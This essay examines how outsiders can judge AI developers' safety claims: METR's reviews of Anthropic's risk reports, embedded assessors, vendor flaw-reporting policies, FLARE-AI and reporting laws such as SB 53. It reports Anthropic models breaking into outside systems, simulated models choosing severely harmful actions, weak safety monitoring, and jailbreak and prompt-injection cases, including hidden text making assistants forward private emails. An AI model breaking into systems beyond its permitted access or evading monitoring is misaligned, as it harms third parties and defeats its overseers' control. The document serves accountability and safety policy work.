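This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. The strength of the result depends on how often the search would catch a break-in, and the only evidence of that in Anthropic's summary is that it caught all four known incidents. If it catches each incident with probability *q*, it catches all four with probability *q*⁴, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.47. We can therefore be 95% confident only that it catches roughly half of such incidents or more. Anthropic also designed the search after it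 knew about all four, which made them slightly easier to find again. The count would also leave out any incident less severe than these four.

Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. Those last two did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated so, as Anthropic says, the 30% isn't an estimate of what they would do on the real internet.

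### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August, between the two accounts of the break-ins. In its risk reports, the company estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

The dates don't show that the break-ins caused the change. The assessment covers the period up to 15 July, nine days before Anthropic identified the first three incidents, and the company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The February rating is more awkward for Anthropic because an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January without the company knowing. One intrusion is far from a catastrophe and would not necessarily have changed the rating, but Anthropic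 judged its models' behaviour while unaware of some of the worst of it.

Anthropic also disclosed problems in August that outsiders had little chance of discovering. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions, including a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A company that was only trying to look safe would have left these out, so they make it more believable that Anthropic was trying to give a full account. But because they are mostly evidence of things going wrong, they don't support the "low" risk rating.

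A year without a catastrophe would fit risk ratings of "very low", "low" and "moderate" almost equally well, so a reader has to judge the reasoning behind the rating. Anthropic mainly argues that its models probably can't do serious harm in secret, that they probably don't have severe harmful tendencies the company has missed, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they did. Much of the evidence for these claims is private.

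### What METR agreed with

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

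This last doubt matters most to an outsider deciding how much to rely on the rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's methods produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so a reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low before hearing the rating should be about 84% sure afterwards. METR's agreement is some further evidence because METR had its own reasons, but an outsider should treat it as an informed opinion, not as a test that the models passed.

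METR's main reason, that the models can't do enough damage, will also weaken with time, because it has to be argued again for each more capable model. METR's agreement about the July models does not cover Fable 5.1 or 5.2, which came later. If METR had relied mainly on Anthropic's safeguards, its conclusion might have applied better to a new model with the same protections.

METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help somebody get past it. The information missing from such a report may therefore well be unfavourable to the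 company, even when nobody intends to mislead.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR mostly checked the company's reasoning rather than its records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR says it changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review.

A company's power to veto reviews affects what readers should believe even if the company never uses it. For example, if outside reviewers write 100 reviews, 70 of which agree with the developer, and the developer blocks 20 of the other 30, then 88% of the 80 reviews readers see will agree with it. Anthropic allowed such sharp criticism that it doesn't seem to have been behaving like this developer. Still, METR had accepted the overall rating, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have published a review in which METR rated the risk as high.

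### Embedded assessors

Under newer arrangements, outside assessors work inside the developer. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving access like that of employees. Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news article that six people have company hardware and a workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

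| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR embedded at Anthropic | Assessors embedded at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | The internal risk report | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
| Whether the developer can stop publication | Yes | No | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What the developer can redact | Any part | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

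The loss of the veto has the largest effect of these changes. If Anthropic keeps to it, readers will see unfavourable conclusions as well as favourable ones. Access to internal systems also lets METR look for evidence that the company overlooked or chose not to mention, which a reviewer who sees only the finished report can't do. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish, so readers shouldn't assume that every "independent evaluation" at Anthropic has the same terms as METR's.

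Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way government examiners sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would forbid some relationships of this kind.

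Money seems to be a smaller worry than access. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, which should help it survive a dispute with any one developer. But a group that studies the most advanced models needs developers to give it access. Each developer also chooses its own assessors, and can choose different ones next time if it dislikes the results. An assessor that knows this may soften its criticism slightly without intending to.

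The October review is some evidence that METR doesn't soften its criticism much, since it was harsh about Anthropic's reasoning when Anthropic still had a veto. Gyges's argument about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish its opinion that a model is dangerous but can't stop the company from using the model. This matters less to an outsider who only wants to know what to believe than to a regulator, because an assessor without power can still supply good information.

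### What to infer from a redacted report

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss.

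An invented example shows why that right is valuable. Suppose an assessor examines 20 pieces of evidence, 10 reassuring and 10 worrying, and the developer redacts 12. If the developer removes only what competitors could use, that might be six of each kind, leaving four reassuring pieces and four worrying ones. If it favours itself, it might remove three reassuring pieces and nine worrying ones, leaving seven and one. Readers of the second version would think the evidence was overwhelmingly reassuring, and they couldn't tell from the remaining eight pieces that the redactions were biased. The assessor's conclusion is the same in both cases because it rests on all 20 pieces.

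In a heavily redacted report, the conclusion deserves more weight than the visible evidence, provided that the developer could not alter the conclusion. This reverses the usual advice to look at the evidence and ignore the conclusion. Readers are then trusting METR's judgement and honesty instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but readers still can't check the reasoning.

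In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Accountants have settled methods for verifying a company's cash balance, but there are none for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and developers seldom make claims about this that are precise enough to verify. Experts could improve the methods by criticising one another's reasoning in public, but only if they can see the evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about them. This supports Cotra's argument, since a second group of assessors with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

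Greater access made METR's findings more specific. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data as well as the internal report. The section concerns the danger that models take over AI research and speed it up too much. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this as an outsider's misunderstanding, since METR had seen much of what Anthropic's staff had seen.

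When METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May, it also accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate. In all three reviews, METR agreed with the rating but doubted the case for it. A newspaper could accurately report any of them as an independent evaluator confirming Anthropic's assessment, but readers would miss METR's doubts, which are more useful to know about than its agreement.

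## Laws and proposals for reporting AI flaws

METR can read Anthropic's internal evidence because Anthropic allows it to, and AI developers still mostly decide for themselves which weaknesses to reveal. A rule that applied to all developers could make their statements easier to believe, because readers would no longer have to guess why one company disclosed a weakness and another didn't. Rules also matter for outside researchers, because a false assurance can go uncorrected for years if the people who could contradict it have nowhere to report what they find or have signed an agreement not to talk about it.

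### Which flaws vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) of the University of Edinburgh studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They chose the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories, then looked for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

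Of the 264 vendors, 40% paid for valid reports, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 36% had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how many of those vendors' policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share that accept it |
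|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying the vendor's model | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |

These percentages leave out every vendor that took no position. Only about 4% of all 264 vendors expressly accepted reports of prompt injection, and about 1% accepted reports of jailbreaks. The true shares are probably higher, because a vendor may accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't mention. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for instance, had fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy said nothing about AI. Ten other vendors ran private programmes whose rules the researchers couldn't see.

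Google excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be infeasible. The first reason explains why vendors treat jailbreaks differently from prompt injections, since jailbreaks don't usually harm the customer. But a user who obtains instructions for a weapon through a jailbreak may harm people who have never used the product. The second reason is a fair argument against promising a fix, but a company can still learn from a report about a weakness it can't remove. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because no one can fix them directly.

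The study's data end in August 2025, and some developers have since changed their practice. According to Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

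For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI still required researchers to join a programme and keep their findings confidential. Anthropic required this even after a jailbreak was fixed. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that government pressure over Fable made Anthropic more open about cyber jailbreaks, since the weapons jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

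Nondisclosure agreements with testers affect how much an outsider should trust a developer's security claims. If a developer says that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for its model, skilled testers are the people most likely to know otherwise, and many of them may have agreed not to say so.

### A common form, legal protection and a coordinator

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 researchers, proposed a different system for reporting AI flaws. Its lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, called existing practice "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Some people posted working jailbreaks on social media, while others told only one company about a flaw that affected several.

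*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal for researchers to fill in a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. When the flaw concerns a model's output, they would also estimate how often the output appears in response to relevant prompts. This estimate would help both developers and researchers. A developer can fairly dismiss a screenshot of one bad answer as a fluke, but not if the researcher got the same answer in 40 of 100 attempts.

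Under the proposal, developers would also promise not to take legal action against researchers acting in good faith, unless the company had evidence that the researcher had broken its testing rules. A company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which researchers often need for testing. Some vendors already offered similar legal protection, which Piao and colleagues found in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others.

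The third part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to every company affected, decide when the public should learn of a sensitive flaw, and handle requests for more time. Such a center would suit AI because an attack that works on one model often works on others. But if it kept details of attacks that still worked on many companies' models, criminals would have a strong reason to break into it.

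### How a report travels through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website launched in July 2026, implements much of this proposal. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They then consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A researcher might discover, for example, that hidden text in a shared document makes three companies' assistants forward private emails. On the FLARE-AI site, she first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site stops and directs her to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise it shows her the questions relevant to her case.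 She must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, databases and government agencies to send it to. She chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it herself.

One possible recipient is CERT/CC, the centre that has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts would review the report and, if it had merit, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They could also assign a CVE and publish a note for users. CERT/CC could therefore inform customers even if one of the three companies refused to.

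Little of this was running at the launch. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) called the site a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped improve the form. But Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

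FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default. This makes it a poor target for thieves, but FLARE-AI therefore can't count how many reports each developer has ignored. CERT/CC or one of the incident databases would have to do that. The site also can't make a developer respond, so its value depends largely on who agrees to receive reports and what they do with them.

### Four sets of legal duties

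Four sets of rules now require some AI developers to report certain events, or soon will. Two are European and two are American.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of software and connected devices | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
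| What they report | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | Serious incidents involving the model | "Critical safety incidents" | Critical safety incidents |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Who receives the report | National cyber response teams and the EU agency ENISA | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
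| What the public learns | Affected users get a warning | Summaries of safety documents, where necessary | Yearly summary, first due in January 2027 | Yearly report from 2028 |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must follow its early warning with a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the problem. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers file everything through one online tool, described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

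If these rules had applied in 2025, Fortinet would have had to warn the authorities within a day of learning that attackers were using the flaw in FortiWeb, and to tell affected customers what to do. But TechTarget notes that a manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw that it patches before anyone exploits it. Aonan Guan's attacks on three coding agents would probably not have required a report, because there was no sign that criminals had used them.

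The duty to report also depends on what the manufacturer knows. A customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, but the Act doesn't require companies to search their old products for problems. A company that rarely reads its own logs will therefore have less to report. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems for months before anyone at the company looked for break-ins.

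The Act may cover some prompt injections. If criminals use hidden text to steal data through an AI browser, the weakness looks like an exploited flaw in a software product. But the Act generally doesn't cover a model that customers use only through a website. Jailbreaks are also hard to fit under the Act, because the user is attacking the developer's restrictions rather than another person's computer.

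The rest of the Act applies from December 2027, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. Manufacturers will then have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, including which products are affected and how serious each flaw is. They may delay publication, if they can justify it, until users have had a chance to install the patch. This publication requirement is the strongest legal remedy for silent patches among the four sets of rules. Manufacturers that give authorities misleading information when asked can be fined up to €5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, but the Act has no general ban on exaggerated security claims in advertising.

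**The EU code of practice.** The EU published its code for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, a signatory must report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten days, and other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health or property, within 15 days.

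Under the code, developers should have safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking and must describe them to the AI Office, so it deals with jailbreaks more directly than the other three. However, developers don't have to report each jailbreak, and the public may get only a summary of what the AI Office receives. Prompt injection matters under the code mainly if it leads to a serious incident. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, including for misleading answers to its requests for information. This helps protect the regulator from false statements, but it only indirectly benefits customers who read the developer's website.

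**California's SB 53.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duty to report covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's internal parameters without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
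- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A prompt injection that took $10,000 from each of 1,000 customers' bank accounts would do $10 million in damage, a hundredth of the law's $1 billion threshold. The break-ins of July 2026 also did far less damage than that threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to report them only if a model's deception had met the fourth definition.

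The public will see few details even of incidents that qualify for reporting. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the incident reports through public records requests. State legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first for 1 January 2027.

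SB 53's publication requirements are more useful to outsiders. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. If it redacts anything, it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

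SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban would probably cover a false claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak, if the safeguards were meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks. It probably would not cover an assurance that an email assistant ignores hidden instructions, because the potential harm is much smaller. In that case, customers would have to rely on ordinary consumer law, which the FTC used against Workado's claim of 98% accuracy.

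Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

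The main difference is that New York allows 72 hours for reporting, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline will help officials in an emergency, but not with events that neither law covers. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. The Department of Financial Services and the state's attorney general can both enforce the act. It gives private individuals no right to sue, as IRMI notes, so a customer who relied on a false statement couldn't use the act in court.

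None of these rules requires a developer to report a prompt injection or jailbreak merely because a researcher has found one that works. The Cyber Resilience Act can apply once criminals use a prompt injection against a covered product. The two state laws cover neither kind of attack unless the result is catastrophic or fits one of their other narrow definitions. Under these rules, developers would still have been free to choose whether to report most of the weaknesses they have discussed publicly, from the hidden instructions in OpenAI's browser tests to Amazon's method for getting around Fable's safeguards.

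### Stating test conditions and publishing failures

A better rule could start by requiring companies to publish the test conditions with any figure. A company might write, "In October, an outside team attacked version 3.2 of our browser agent with the safeguards customers have. It tried 120 scenarios, with up to 100 adaptive attempts at each, and succeeded in 9." A reader could compare this result with a later one, or repeat the test with a better attacker. The main objection is that anyone who knows how a test works can prepare for it, but a company can publish the number of attempts and the kind of attacker without revealing the scenarios. Gray Swan, for example, withholds its scenarios even from the developers it tests.

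Reporting a test's conditions accurately doesn't help much if the developer publishes only its successes. The demanding test in the invented example at the start passed 90% of good defences and 10% of bad ones, so one pass raised the chance that a defence was good from 30% to 79%. If the developer instead commissions ten such tests from different teams and publishes only a pass, and the results are independent, a bad defence has a 65% chance of passing at least once and a good one is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.5, so the published pass raises the chance that the defence is good only from 30% to 40%. That makes it about as strong as evidence as the developer's unsupported assurance, even though the outside team did nothing wrong.

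A developer should therefore also publish the tests its product failed, or at least how many tests it commissioned. Companies object that this punishes the most open among them, as happened when Anthropic's detailed figures made it look worse than Google. This is a strong objection to voluntary disclosure, but it would be much weaker if every developer had to disclose. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose that an independent clearinghouse publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Readers would still have to interpret these counts carefully, because more people try to break popular models.

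### Notices of fixes and deadlines

When a developer fixes a flaw, customers need to know whether they were exposed. For ordinary software, a notice can list the affected versions. This is harder for AI because a developer may change a model on its own servers without giving users a new version number. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report, they need to know the model, its version, how the person was using it and sometimes where the person was. Developers could give customers the same details. If there is no version number, the notice can give dates instead. For example, Microsoft could have told Copilot customers that audit logs from before 17 August 2025 might be incomplete. The notice should also state whether the fix is only partial.

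Deadlines are the most tested part of the norm, largely because of Project Zero, but AI is making them harder to apply. In July, *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the year's count of flaws in popular technology products was on pace to roughly double. Many other flaw reports are worthless, and *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes a flood of machine-generated reports that is overloading security teams and disrupting bug bounties.

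A company that receives 1,000 reports a month, 30 of them real, and can examine only 200 chosen at random will find about six of the real ones. Under a strict deadline, researchers would publish the other 24 before the company had read them. One solution is to count the deadline from the day someone outside the company confirms the flaw, since the company could delay the deadline by confirming slowly. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could do this if it had enough staff.

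For weaknesses that nobody can fix, the deadline should apply to warning customers. A developer could have 30 days to tell them what an attacker can do and which features to switch off, without giving the wording of the attack.

### Sealing a finding with a hash

A company with good reason to keep a finding secret for a while can publish a hash of it now, then use the hash later to prove that it had the finding and has not altered it. Anthropic does this for the flaws it reports in other people's software. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. Changing one letter produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code.

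If the sealed finding is short, a reader may be able to guess it and check the guess against the hash. For example, if the text is just "Attack success rate: 14.0%", a reader can compute the hashes for all 1,001 possible rates from 0.0% to 100.0% and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random string to the text before computing the hash, and reveals the string along with the text.

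Hashes could settle some disputes between researchers and vendors. GitHub told Guan that his attack was a known issue, and outsiders had to take its word for when it had learned of the problem. If GitHub had published a hash of its internal report in 2025, it could have released the report in 2026 and proved it had known since 2025. A researcher who finds a jailbreak could immediately publish a hash of its wording and a description of what it achieves, then release the wording once it is safe to do so.

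The main weakness is that a company can choose which sealed documents to open. It could seal one predicting that its new safeguards will hold and another predicting that they will fail, then reveal whichever turned out right. So the norm should require a numbered public list of sealed documents, with a date by which the company must open each one or explain why it hasn't. Before running a test, the company should seal its plan, including what would count as failure.

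### Penalties for false claims

Fines make lying more expensive, but existing ones may be too small to deter the largest developers. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million. It is now $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with more than $500 million. If a false security claim brought in an extra $5 million and had a one in ten chance of being exposed, the expected fine would be $100,000. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for the expected fine to outweigh the gain, leaving aside damage to the company's reputation.

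Larger fines might lead companies to say less, as the SolarWinds case suggested. Regulators can reduce this problem by making some statements compulsory. A developer that must publish its test results can't avoid the risk of a fine by publishing praise for its own commitment to safety instead. California requires some statements about catastrophic risk, but not about everyday prompt injection.

Companies also need to be able to make honest mistakes in their public statements without being heavily penalized. In July 2026 Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins mainly on a misconfigured test, and in September it corrected that explanation. If the first explanation had exposed Anthropic to a heavy fine, it might have waited months before explaining anything, or been slower to admit the mistake. SB 53 addresses this problem with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the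 exception also makes deliberate lies harder to prove, because a regulator has to find out what the company knew at the time.

Employees are often the only people who can supply evidence that a developer made a false statement. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation, including a false statement covered by the law. A developer has more reason to be truthful when it knows its staff can safely report a lie, even if the fine is modest.
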